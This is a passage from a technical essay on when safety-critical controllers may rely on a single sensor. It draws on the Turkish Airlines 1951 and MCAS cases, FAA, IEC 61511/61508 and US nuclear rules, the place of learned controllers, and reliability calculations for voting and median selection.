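exida offers the 90 per cent as a representative value for calculations, and companies disagree about how far to trust it. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), a conference abstract, reports that some companies give alarms no credit at all, while others assume that an alarm can reduce the risk by a factor of up to 100. A spread that wide suggests that the credit depends heavily on company judgement. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies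 do enough to make sure the 90 per cent is real, and stresses that the instrument behind the alarm must be in good working order.

Pilots may have only seconds to respond to a wrong reading, and the evidence about how they will respond is weak. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that a pilot would act immediately to relieve abnormal control forces, but this assumption did not hold on the MCAS flights. The NTSB notes that a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

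The NTSB asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions. A General Aviation Manufacturers Association working group made pilot response time one of twelve topics for its recommendations (GAMA, 2023). The FAA later aimed to issue revised guidance on determining pilot reaction times by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. An entry such as "the pilot will notice" is a guess until the designer has test results for that failure.

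### Turkish Airlines Flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam Schiphol Airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The main account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing radio signals reflected from the ground. The autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically, used the left altimeter's height reading and would switch to the right altimeter only if the left one reported a fault. During the approach, the left altimeter read −8 feet and marked the value as usable, while the right altimeter was working correctly.

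The autothrottle was designed to bring the engines to idle for touchdown once the aircraft was below 27 feet with the flaps out for landing, but it did so at about 2,000 feet. The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, so it continued to fly the approach. As the speed fell, it kept raising the nose to stay on the descent path.

Nothing looked wrong for the first 70 seconds. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the normal descent path, so the crew needed to descend and slow down, and idle thrust does both. Then the speed dropped below the selected 144 knots and kept falling. The stick shaker went off 24 seconds later, at about 460 feet.

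The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the autothrottle pulled them back to idle. Full thrust came nine seconds after the stick shaker began. By then the aircraft had stalled at 400 to 450 feet, and recovering from a stall takes about 500 to 800 feet of altitude. In simulator tests, the aircraft recovered if the pilots applied full thrust as soon as the stick shaker started.

The crew had noticed the altimeter fault. The captain's display showed −8 feet, a false landing-gear warning sounded several times, and one of the pilots mentioned the altimeter during the approach. But they did not know that the reading could affect the engines. Dekker's (2009) *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Dutch Safety Board, found that no pilot manual or training explained that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter. The crew were using the right-hand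 autopilot, and their training would have led them to think that this protected them.

The Dutch Safety Board's report emphasizes that the crew should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet, because they had not finished preparing to land, and that nobody was watching the airspeed. Dekker's report emphasizes that the crew had to notice that the aircraft did not stop slowing down, and that research shows people are bad at noticing when something fails to happen. The Board is right that the airspeed display gave the crew a chance to catch the problem. But a qualified crew with an experienced captain missed that chance, so a designer deciding whether one altimeter is enough should give more weight to Dekker's point.

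### What the row would have shown

A row for the left altimeter would begin with a reading stuck below 27 feet during an approach. This leads to idle thrust and, if nobody intervenes, a stall. The autothrottle has complete authority, since it can close the thrust levers and will close them again if a pilot pushes them forward without disconnecting it. The aircraft crashed less than two minutes after thrust went to idle, and its speed had been below target for only 24 seconds when the stick shaker started. The airspeed display gave the crew independent evidence. The right altimeter could have exposed the error at once, but the autothrottle did not compare the two.

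Boeing already knew much of this. In 2004, one of its safety boards reviewed two incidents in which negative altimeter readings had put the autothrottle into the same landing mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that there was no safety problem, partly because it judged that pilots had enough warnings to intervene in time. The weak entry in the row was therefore the one that relied on pilots to detect the fault, as it would be again with MCAS. The table does not help if the people filling it in accept that entry too easily.

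The failure statistics also made the risk look smaller than it was. Data from the accident aircraft contained 148 wrong altimeter readings in 1,143 flights, or about one every 23 flight hours if the average flight lasted three hours. Pilots had reported only a few of them. The Dutch Safety Board also questioned dividing such failures by total flying time, since the landing mode could activate only during an approach. A low failure rate is therefore a poor reason to leave a wrong reading out of the analysis, at least until someone has checked how the failures were counted.

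From 2006, some new 737s had software that allowed the landing mode only if the two altimeters agreed to within 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, could not use it, and in tests after the accident even the new software did not always prevent the unwanted mode. After the crash, Boeing advised crews to monitor their instruments carefully. Dekker objected that, even with such advice, a single failure could cause the same accident.

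### Conditions for accepting one sensor

A controller may reasonably act on one unvoted sensor if its designers can show all of the following:

1. The analysis covers everything that uses the channel, including alarms, displays and trips.
2. No row ends in serious harm, because either the controller's limited authority keeps the outcome harmless or a safeguard acts in time.
3. Any limit on authority applies to the total movement, works whatever the sensor reads, and holds in every operating mode that the analysis relies on.
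4. Any safeguard uses a different sensor and leaves a margin after detection, decision and the equipment's response.
5. A person counts as a safeguard only with a clear sign from a different sensor, a known response, and a successful test that reproduced the sensor fault and its side effects.
6. Calibration is frequent enough to catch drift while its effects are still harmless.

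## What aviation, process-plant and nuclear rules allow

Aviation, process-plant and US nuclear rules do not ban designs that depend on one sensor outright. In aviation, whether such a design is allowed depends mainly on how bad the outcome of a wrong reading could be. In process plants, it depends on whether the sensor belongs to the protection system. US nuclear rules also address sensors that the control and protection systems share.

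### Aviation: the worst outcome sets the standard

The main US rule for systems on large airliners is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). It requires manufacturers to match the severity of each failure condition to a permitted probability. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the guidance on complying with the rule, gives these numbers:

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability | Average per flight hour |
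|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

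Paragraph (b)(1)(ii) also requires that no single failure result in a catastrophic condition. Designers have to assume that any one component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that failure is. A manufacturer therefore can't justify relying on a single sensor by showing that it fails only once in ten billion hours. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, such as a theoretical failure so physically implausible that nobody expects it ever to happen.

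A second sensor doesn't automatically satisfy the requirement. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent of each other. If the same icing can freeze both angle-of-attack vanes, the loss of both counts as one failure.

For failure conditions less severe than catastrophic, the rules limit only the probability, so a single sensor can comply if it is reliable enough. Even the "major" target is demanding. The altimeters on the Turkish Airlines aircraft that crashed at Amsterdam gave a wrong reading about once every 23 flight hours. To meet the target of 10⁻⁵ an hour, no more than about one in 4,300 of those readings could have led to a major failure condition.

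Whether a design may rely on one sensor therefore depends on how the resulting failure is classed. According to the NTSB's review of the 737 MAX, Boeing had classed a false MCAS command in normal flight as major, which allowed a design with one angle-of-attack vane. Had Boeing classed it as catastrophic, the rules would have barred a single vane, however reliable. Boeing based its classification on an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond.

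### What the 2024 revision changed

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect on 26 September 2024, revised section 25.1309 and added definitions of the severity and probability classes to section 25.4. The older wording, reprinted in LegalFix's *§ 25.1309*, required any failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be extremely improbable. Designers already followed the fail-safe principle, which assumes that single failures will happen, but the revision put the ban on catastrophic single failures into the text of section 25.1309.

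The FAA also addressed latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur. If an aircraft has two sensors and the backup has been dead for weeks, one more failure could cause a crash, even though the system was designed with redundancy. The FAA acknowledged that its previous rules did not prevent such a design from being certified.

Under the new paragraph (b)(5), a manufacturer may accept a catastrophic condition that takes two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight, only by showing three things:

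1. Adding more fault tolerance is impractical.
2. With the hidden failure already present, the average probability that further failures cause the catastrophe is remote, or about 10⁻⁵ an hour.
3. The combined probability of the relevant hidden failures is no more than 1 in 1,000.

Suppose the backup sensor develops a hidden fault once in a million hours on average. If mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, the probability that it has failed just before a test is about 1 in 1,000, so a longer interval would break the third condition. A design that only just met the second and third conditions would still miss the overall target for a catastrophic condition, because multiplying 1/1,000 by 10⁻⁵ an hour gives 10⁻⁸ an hour, ten times that target.

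European rules use the word "redundancy" in the first of these conditions. The FAA chose "fault tolerance" instead because manufacturers might have read "redundancy" as requiring a particular design. The FAA rule specifies the required result and lets the manufacturer decide how many sensors to use.

The revision changed little for manufacturers that sell in Europe, because they already had to comply with EASA's rules. EASA had adopted the main changes to its version of section 25.1309 in 2003 and the common criteria for hidden failures in 2020, so the FAA expected the extra cost to be minimal. The new text applies to new designs and to sufficiently significant changes to old ones, so airlines do not have to refit the aircraft they already fly.

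Paragraph (c) now requires the aircraft to inform crews of unsafe conditions early enough for them to act. Following a law Congress passed after the MAX crashes, the new guidance also recommends that manufacturers document the pilot response times they assume.

### Process plants: how a trip gets its SIL

IEC 61511-1 is the main international standard for protection systems in process plants. Edition 2.1, *Functional safety* (2017), covers the whole safety instrumented system, from sensors to valves. The standard is not law, and national regulations take precedence over it. "Allowed" here means that a design complies with the standard.

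IEC 61511 requires a team to work out the safety integrity level (SIL) of each automatic trip from the plant's risks, and does not prescribe one for a reactor or a boiler. Under clause 8, the team identifies the possible accidents, estimates how often each would happen, and compares that frequency with the maximum the company or the law allows. Under clause 9, the team divides the necessary risk reduction among the plant's protection layers, such as relief valves, alarms and automatic trips. The share assigned to an automatic trip determines its SIL.

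Suppose the reactor's cooling control fails dangerously once every 10 years, and the company will tolerate a runaway reaction once in 5,000 years. If the trip is the only protection, it may fail on at most one demand in 500, so its average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) can be no higher than 0.002, which falls in SIL 2. If the company would tolerate a runaway only once in 20,000 years, the limit would be 0.0005, which falls in SIL 3.

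The next table combines NTNU's SIL bands with the minimum hardware fault tolerance (HFT) from a wall chart by the instrument maker PR electronics. HFT is the number of faults a group of sensors can have and still work. Low demand means the plant needs the trip no more than once a year.

| SIL | PFDavg in low demand | Dangerous failures per hour in high or continuous demand | Minimum HFT in low demand | Minimum HFT in high or continuous demand |
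|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 2 | 2 |

An HFT of 0 means that one fault may disable the function, so the standard allows a single sensor for any SIL 1 trip and for a SIL 2 trip in low demand. The reactor's trip is in the second group because a demand comes only once in 10 years. The standard would therefore allow one thermometer to be the only sensor protecting against a runaway reaction, as long as the whole trip, including its logic and valves, achieves the PFDavg of 0.002.

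At SIL 3, the reactor would need sensors that can tolerate one fault (an HFT of 1). Two thermometers could provide this if either one can trip the plant, and so could three with two-out-of-three voting. Two thermometers would not be enough if a trip required both, because one stuck thermometer could prevent it.

The minimum hardware fault tolerance (HFT) also varies between standards. Rockwell Automation's *SIL Requirements*, instructions for users of its safety controllers, gives a minimum HFT of 1 for high-demand SIL 2 functions under IEC 61511, but 0 under IEC 62061, the machinery standard. These minimums are evidently expert judgments, which differ between industries.

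### The same transmitter under IEC 61508

Manufacturers of safety devices work to IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives. It offers two ways to set the minimum HFT. Route 2H relies on extensive data from equipment in service, and the PR electronics chart gives it the same minimums as IEC 61511. Route 1H depends on the safe failure fraction (SFF), which NTNU defines as follows:

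SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

λS is the rate of safe failures, λDD is the rate of dangerous failures that the device detects in itself, and λDU is the rate of dangerous failures that it does not detect. If a plant relies on a thermometer to detect overheating, the thermometer sticking at an ordinary temperature is a failure that counts toward λDU.

Route 1H also separates simple devices, whose failures engineers fully understand (type A), from complex ones (type B). Smart transmitters, which contain a microprocessor, usually count as type B. The table shows the highest SIL allowed for each arrangement.

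| SFF | Type A, HFT 0 | Type B, HFT 0 | Type B, HFT 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | None | SIL 1 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

NTNU gives the example of a smart sensor with a safe failure fraction of 85 per cent. To reach safety integrity level (SIL) 2, it needs a hardware fault tolerance of 1, which means the safety function must still work after one hardware fault, so one sensor is not enough. Under IEC 61511's own table, the same sensor could be used alone in a low-demand SIL 2 trip.

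The SFF can be misleading, although Route 1H, which relies on it, seems the more cautious of the two routes. Suppose that, in a billion hours, a transmitter has 300 safe failures, 550 dangerous failures that it detects and 150 that it does not. Its SFF is 850/1,000, or 85 per cent. A second model has the same number of dangerous failures of each kind but 800 safe ones, perhaps because it shuts down needlessly. Its SFF is 1,350/1,500, or 90 per cent, so unlike the first, it may serve alone at SIL 2. Yet it is no less likely to send a dangerous false reading, and it is more likely to cause nuisance trips.

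IEC 61511's table avoids that oddity but depends more on the failure data. Route 2H requires engineers to work out how confident they can be in each failure rate, and NTNU notes that a single estimate is not enough. If a plant has ten thermometers and its staff remember no failures, it would have a weak case for relying on a single thermometer.

### Ordinary control may use one transmitter

These minimums apply to safety instrumented systems. The basic process control system does not have to follow IEC 61511's design rules, so its loops may use one transmitter each. The standard limits how much a company may rely on that system when it calculates risk.

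Under clause 8.2.2, a team that treats a failure of ordinary control as the cause of an accident may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about once in 11 years. HSE uses the same limit. Ed Marszal, a member of the US committee that works on the standard, calls it "really pessimistic" in a podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis. He reckons that at this rate a small plant with 100 loops would have 10 such failures a year, which is more than he thinks plants see.

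Marszal still defends the limit because equipment failure rates leave out much of what goes wrong. Operators can switch a loop to manual, and engineers can change it, without the formal review that a protection system would require. A company can claim a better figure, but it is then claiming that the loop is a SIL 1 safety controller or better, and it must design, test and maintain the loop accordingly.

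Without a separate trip, any dangerous failure of the reactor's controller could cause a runaway reaction. Limiting runaways to one in 5,000 years would mean the controller could fail dangerously no more than 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which is SIL 3 in continuous demand. The controller would need an HFT of at least 1, and its software and valves would also have to meet the standard. Adding an independent SIL 2 trip is usually much easier and lets the controller keep its single thermometer.

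Clause 9.3.2 sets a second limit. When ordinary control helps prevent an accident, a company may claim that this control reduces the risk by a factor of at most 10. Kenexis gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the control system can turn the burners down to a small flame, which protects the tubes and avoids a costly shutdown. The company may count this function as a protection layer only if it documents and tests the function and can show that the function is independent of whatever caused the low flow.

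Clause 9.3.4 limits how many times the ordinary control system can appear in the calculation for one accident. Kenexis explains that full independence would allow only one appearance, but the committee thought that too strict and allowed two. In the furnace example, the control system might cause the low flow, sound the alarm and turn down the burners. Those are three appearances, so the company cannot take credit for both the alarm and the burner control. A standby controller that takes over when the main one breaks does not solve the problem, because it would make the same mistake if it received the same false reading.

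### Sharing a sensor between control and protection

Using the same sensor for the controller and the trip saves money but is dangerous. Clause 11.2 of IEC 61511, which covers general design requirements, forbids it where a failure of the shared sensor would upset the control and create a need for the trip, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Clause 9.4 also requires the team to consider causes that could disable several protection layers at once.

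Suppose the reactor's shared thermometer sticks below the setpoint once in 50 years. The trip receives the same false reading, so the reactor runs away once in 50 years, 100 times more often than the company will tolerate. A more reliable valve or logic unit in the trip would not change that rate.

A trip's average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) can hide the danger of sharing a sensor with the control system. Multiplying PFDavg by the demand rate assumes that the trip's failures are independent of the cause of the demand. If the trip and the controller share a thermometer, a SIL 2 trip may work 499 times out of 500 on average, yet fail every time the thermometer sticks low.

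Sharing sensors between the controller and the trip is easier to defend when there are several. If three thermometers feed the trip and the controller uses one of them, two working thermometers can still trip the plant if that one sticks. Both must then work, because a trip needs two votes and the stuck thermometer cannot supply one. US nuclear rules specifically address this situation.

### Nuclear plants: the fault that causes the upset

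General Design Criterion 24, in Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50, covers the separation of protection and control systems in US nuclear power plants and allows the two to share components. If a shared component or channel fails or is taken out of service, what remains must still meet all of the protection system's requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence.

Clause 6.3 of IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear safety systems, covers cases where a single event can both cause a control action that creates a need for protection and disable the main channels that provide it. The designer must then supply either other channels that the event cannot disable or other equipment that detects and handles the problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations have long incorporated the 1991 edition, although IEEE published a newer one in 2018.

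The water level in a steam generator is the classic case. In a pressurised-water reactor, hot water from the core flows through tubes in the steam generator and boils the water around them. If this water runs low, the core loses its main means of cooling. A controller adjusts the feedwater flow to keep the level steady, and a trip system shuts the reactor down if at least two of three level readings are too low.

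Suppose the controller uses only channel A, which fails high and reads 95 per cent when the true level is 50 per cent (the numbers are invented). The controller cuts the feedwater and the true level falls. Channels B and C can still trip the reactor when the level reaches the limit. But nuclear designers also have to allow for another independent failure in the protection system. If B is stuck at 50 per cent, only C signals a trip, which is not enough to shut down the reactor, so it keeps running.

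A fourth channel would solve this, because two healthy channels would remain after both failures. A separate trip based on another measurement, such as a mismatch between the steam leaving and the feedwater entering, could also solve it. Median selection is cheaper. The three protection channels send copies of their readings through isolators, which stop electrical faults in the control system from reaching the protection channels. A selector then gives the controller the middle reading.

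With A at 95, B at 50 and C at 51, the median selector passes 51 to the controller, which leaves the feedwater almost unchanged. The failed sensor A still cannot vote for a trip, but its failure no longer causes an upset that would require one. Adding the selector does not change the trip itself.

If A and B both fail high, the middle value is false and the level will fall, with only C left to detect it. This upset requires two sensor failures. The selector could also fail and send the controller a wrong value, but the three protection channels would still be working and could trip the reactor. For this reason, the selector belongs on the control side of the isolators.

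The same arrangement would suit the chemical reactor. Its three thermometers could feed a two-out-of-three trip at 110 °C, and the controller could use their middle reading. This arrangement would still depend on the sensors failing independently.

### Where a learned controller fits

In a process plant, a learned controller that adjusts valves in normal operation would usually count as ordinary control, so the HFT minimums would not apply to its inputs. The controller could take forty readings, each from a single transmitter, or depend almost entirely on one of them, and the plant could still comply with IEC 61511 if its protection system met the standard on its own. The arrangement at ENEOS, which left the existing alarms and interlocks active, follows this pattern.

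The weak point is the assumed failure rate. Companies commonly assume that an ordinary loop fails once in 10 years, but clause 8.2.2 only sets this as the lowest rate they may assume. Kenexis points out that the figure comes from corporate standards, not from examining the particular loop. Decades of experience suggest that it is cautious for PID loops, but nobody has comparable experience with learned controllers, which can also make several wrong moves at once in response to one false reading. A team that enters "once in 10 years" for a learned controller should have evidence for it.

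The scenarios may need revision as well. If a PID loop fails, one valve usually goes to the wrong position. A learned controller that moves both the coolant valve and the feed valve could cut the cooling and raise the feed because of one stuck thermometer. The reactor might then heat faster than 2 °C a minute, and a trip set at 110 °C might act too late.

If the controller itself has to keep the plant safe, it falls under the safety standards and must meet much stricter requirements. IEC 61511 refers software written in general-purpose programming languages to IEC 61508-3, which advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A learned controller would also be hard to classify as a type A device, because engineers would have to fully understand how it behaves when something fails.

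Aviation has no comparable exemption for ordinary control. Section 25.1309 applies to any system on the aircraft, so a learned function that could cause a catastrophe through one false reading would break the rule. In a US nuclear plant, a learned controller could be outside the safety system, but Criterion 24 would still apply to every sensor it shared with the protection channels. Giving the controller all three level readings would not reproduce the median selector, because training could leave it relying mostly on channel A.

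Official guidance on AI has not set a minimum number of sensors for process plants. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI and functional safety, and distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that is outside the function but can still affect it. A learned coolant controller is the second kind, because its mistakes create demands on the trip. But TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can inform engineers but cannot impose requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a more formal successor, TS 22440.

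In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The four principles are to understand the risks of AI, decide whether it suits the task, govern and test it, and keep it under human oversight with safety measures in place. They give a company good reasons to examine the data its controller receives, but none of them specifies how many hardware faults a system must tolerate, as a hardware fault tolerance (HFT) table does.

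A company that installs a learned controller therefore has to set its own standard for the inputs. It can reasonably start from the plant's existing safety case, first checking whether any sensor feeds both the controller and a trip, and whether each trip still acts in time if the controller makes the worst moves it can.

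## Choosing how many sensors to fit and how to vote them

Extra sensors can supply either votes for a trip or the value that a controller uses. Béla Lipták, a consultant who answers readers' questions in Control Global, distinguishes voting from median selection. A temperature switch only opens or closes at a set point, so it can be used for voting but not for median selection, which requires a numerical reading.

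The two methods are still closely related. The middle of three readings is above 110 °C exactly when at least two of the readings are, so tripping on the median gives the same result as 2oo3 voting. Likewise, a high-temperature trip on the higher of two readings is equivalent to 1oo2 voting, and one on the lower reading is equivalent to 2oo2.

### Four ways to vote on a trip

A failed trip sensor can cause an unnecessary shutdown or prevent a necessary one. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* calls the first a safe failure and the second a dangerous failure, which are the industry's terms. For the reactor's trip, a thermometer stuck high is a safe failure, and one stuck low is a dangerous failure.

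| Arrangement | Needed for a trip | One thermometer sticks low | One thermometer sticks high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | The only thermometer | No trip when needed | False trip |
| 1oo2 | Either of two | The other still trips the plant | False trip |
| 2oo2 | Both of two | No trip when needed | No false trip |
| 2oo3 | Any two of three | The other two trip the plant | No false trip |

With two thermometers, the engineers have to choose which kind of failure to tolerate. A third thermometer lets the trip tolerate one failure of either kind, which is why 2oo3 is popular despite being the most expensive and complex of the four.

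### The chance that the trip fails

NTNU's *Calculation of system reliability metrics* derives simple formulas for PFDavg, the average chance that the trip fails when needed. Let λ be the rate at which one thermometer develops dangerous faults that nobody notices, and τ the time between tests. The chance that the thermometer is broken at time t after a test is about λt, which averages to λτ/2 over the interval.

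A 1oo2 trip fails only if both thermometers are broken. If their faults are independent, the chance of this at time t is (λt)², which averages to (λτ)²/3 between tests. Squaring the single-sensor average would give (λτ)²/4, which is too low because each thermometer's chance of being broken peaks at the same time, just before the test. Three thermometers form three pairs, and the loss of any pair defeats a 2oo3 trip, so its average is three times that of 1oo2, or (λτ)². A 2oo2 trip fails if either thermometer is broken, which gives λτ.

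Suppose that λ is 10⁻⁶ an hour and that mechanics test the thermometers once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Then λτ is 0.00876.

| Arrangement | Formula | PFDavg | Failures on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λτ/2 | 0.0044 | 1 in 228 |
| 1oo2 | (λτ)²/3 | 0.000026 | 1 in 39,000 |
| 2oo2 | λτ | 0.0088 | 1 in 114 |
| 2oo3 | (λτ)² | 0.000077 | 1 in 13,000 |

The reactor's SIL 2 trip must achieve a total PFDavg of 0.002. The standard would allow a single thermometer, but at this failure rate it would contribute more than twice that figure, even before counting the logic and valves. The engineers could add thermometers or test the existing one more often. Testing it every four months would reduce its contribution to about 0.0015.

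They should also check the failure rate, because it can matter as much as the voting. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), based mainly on Norwegian oil and gas plants, estimates 0.1 dangerous undetected failures per million hours for a temperature transmitter, 0.48 for pressure, 1.4 for flow and 1.9 for level. The example's rate of 1 is therefore ten times too high for a typical thermometer in that data and too low for a level gauge. At a rate of 0.1, a single thermometer would have a PFDavg of 0.00044, well within the reactor's allowance.

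PTQ (2024) warns against using formulas this simple for real designs. Among other things, they leave out the faults that tests miss. Ottermo and colleagues handle this by splitting the failure rate into faults that the regular test finds and faults that stay hidden until a complete overhaul. If the yearly test finds 90 per cent of faults and the overhaul comes every ten years, the single thermometer's PFDavg is 0.9 × 0.0044 + 0.1 × 0.044, or about 0.0083, nearly double the figure for a test that finds every fault. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) gives spreadsheet formulas that account for incomplete tests, detected faults and common causes.

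If mechanics test the two thermometers in a 1oo2 pair six months apart instead of on the same day, the NTNU formula gives a PFDavg 38 per cent lower, with no extra equipment or tests.

### What the beta factor does to the result

All these formulas assume that the thermometers fail independently. The beta factor, β, corrects for common-cause failures by treating a fixed share of each sensor's failures as shared. In the simplest version, a shared failure disables every sensor at once, so it contributes βλτ/2 however many sensors there are. The independent part shrinks slightly, because its rate is now (1 − β)λ:

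PFDavg for 2oo3 = βλτ/2 + [(1 − β)λτ]²

With β at 5 per cent, the shared part is 0.00022 and the independent part is 0.00007, for a total of about 0.00029. The 2oo3 trip is now about 15 times better than a single thermometer, down from 57 times when the failures were independent. A 1oo2 trip comes out at 0.00024, so it also loses most of its advantage over 2oo3.

In this version, adding sensors of the same kind can reduce the risk by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 20 in this case. A fourth or fifth thermometer reduces only the part of the risk that is already small. Cutting β from 5 to 2.5 per cent would reduce the total by more than a third, from 0.00029 to 0.00018. No number of extra thermometers could do as much, so the money is better spent on reducing β if the engineers can find a way.

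The simplest version also somewhat underestimates how often 2oo3 fails. A shared cause may disable two sensors and leave the third working, which still defeats a vote that needs two. The PDS method, which the Norwegian research institute SINTEF developed, therefore doubles the shared part for 2oo3. The factor of two follows if a cause that disables two particular thermometers also disables the third half of the time, which is a plausible assumption. All three then fail together at a rate of 0.5βλ, and exactly two fail together at 0.5βλ for each of the three pairs, which adds up to 2βλ.

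The value of β is also uncertain. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested a β of 15 per cent for process transmitters. SINTEF's handbook had previously used 6 per cent. The next table shows how much better 2oo3 is than one thermometer under different assumptions.

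| β | Shared causes disable all three | PDS method |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 times | 9 times |
| 10% | 9 times | 5 times |
| 15% | 6 times | 3 times |

A claim of a 57-fold improvement therefore relies on an assumption that field experience contradicts. A range of three to 15 times is more realistic, and it is wide because the result depends on β and how it is defined. Groot (2025), in *Simplified PFD formulae for complex architectures*, complains that safety engineers focus too much on software tools and too little on defining β. The table supports this complaint, since software cannot correct the error introduced by a guessed β.

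### False trips

Kenexis also compares how often each arrangement shuts the plant down unnecessarily. Its example device causes 4.5 false trips in a million hours, or one every 25 years. With 1oo2 the rate doubles, to one every 13 years. With 2oo2 it falls to one every 39,000 years, and with 2oo3 to one every 13,000 years.

The last two figures are unrealistically good because they leave out common causes. If 5 per cent of the false alarms affect all the devices together, a 2oo3 group will trip falsely about once in 500 years. That is still one-twentieth of the rate for a single device. A plant with 100 such groups would have a false trip about every five years, compared with four a year if it used single devices.

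### Choosing a value for the controller

A controller uses its reading constantly, so the useful measure is how often the reading goes wrong, rather than PFDavg, which describes equipment that operates only on demand. Before calculating that rate, the engineers have to decide how to combine several readings into one.

Suppose the reactor is at its setpoint of 80 °C, and its three thermometers read 80, 81 and 50 °C. The third is stuck. The controller has full authority over the coolant.

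| Rule | Value the controller receives | What happens to the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three | 70.3 | Warms until the average is 80, at a true 94.5 °C |
| Median | 80 | Stays at 80 °C |
| Highest | 81 | Settles at 79 °C |
| Lowest | 50 | Keeps heating, because the reading never rises |
| Comparison of the first and third only | None: 80 and 50 disagree | Depends on the response the engineers chose |

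When a controller averages three sensors, a broken one still carries a third of the weight, so the larger its error, the further it pulls the average from the true value.

Choosing the highest reading works here because the fault is on the low side. InstrumentationTools' *Selector Control Functions* shows this arrangement on a cooled vessel with three temperature transmitters, where the controller receives only the highest signal. This protects well against overheating, but if one thermometer stuck at 110, the controller would open the coolant valve fully and leave it open. High selection is therefore suitable where overcooling would only lose some product, but not where it could let unreacted feed build up.

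The median handles a single fault in either direction. It also handles a thermometer stuck at the setpoint, which looks healthy. If the setpoint is 80 and one reading sticks there while the reactor warms to 85, the three readings might be 80, 85 and 86, and the controller uses 85. McMillan makes this point about broken pH electrodes in *Use Middle Signal Selection to Improve pH Measurement Reliability*, and adds that the median removes spikes from a single sensor without the delay a filter would add. If one thermometer fails high and another fails low, the median is still the good reading.

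Nuclear plants adopted the method for the feedwater controllers described earlier. Erin and Adams (1988), in *Feedwater Control System Median Signal Selector*, describe a Westinghouse selector for the Prairie Island plant, and Erin (1989) describes one for Diablo Canyon.

Some systems instead use one master sensor and switch to another when monitoring finds a fault in the master. The patent *Midvalue signal selection and fault detection apparatus and method* argues that monitoring cannot catch every first fault. The Turkish Airlines autothrottle, for example, never switched away from its faulty altimeter.

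The output of median selection can jump when a sensor fails. If healthy thermometers read 78, 80 and 84 and the middle one fails low, the median drops from 80 to 78, and the controller reacts to a temperature change that did not happen. The patent *Continuous Median Failure Control System and Method* deals with such jumps in turbine controls. One remedy is to limit how fast the selected value can move. Another is to correct the fixed offsets between the sensors so that they read nearly alike, but engineers must limit the correction, or the software will cancel out a real drift.

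### How often the controller gets a wrong value

A single thermometer with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour gives its controller a wrong reading 0.0088 times a year, or about once in 114 years. A plant with fifty control loops, each relying on one such thermometer, can expect 0.44 wrong readings a year, or about one every two years and three months.

With median selection, the controller goes wrong only when a second thermometer fails before someone has repaired the first. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, calculate this kind of double failure by multiplying three things: the rate of first failures, the time the failed channel is down, and the rate at which another channel fails during that time. For three thermometers, the first failure comes at a rate of 3λ, and the two that remain fail at a rate of 2λ. Dowell (2021), in *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors*,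 assumes that an alarm reports any sensor that strays from the median and that technicians finish the repair within 72 hours. This gives:

3λ × 72 × 2λ = 6 × 10⁻¹² × 72, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour

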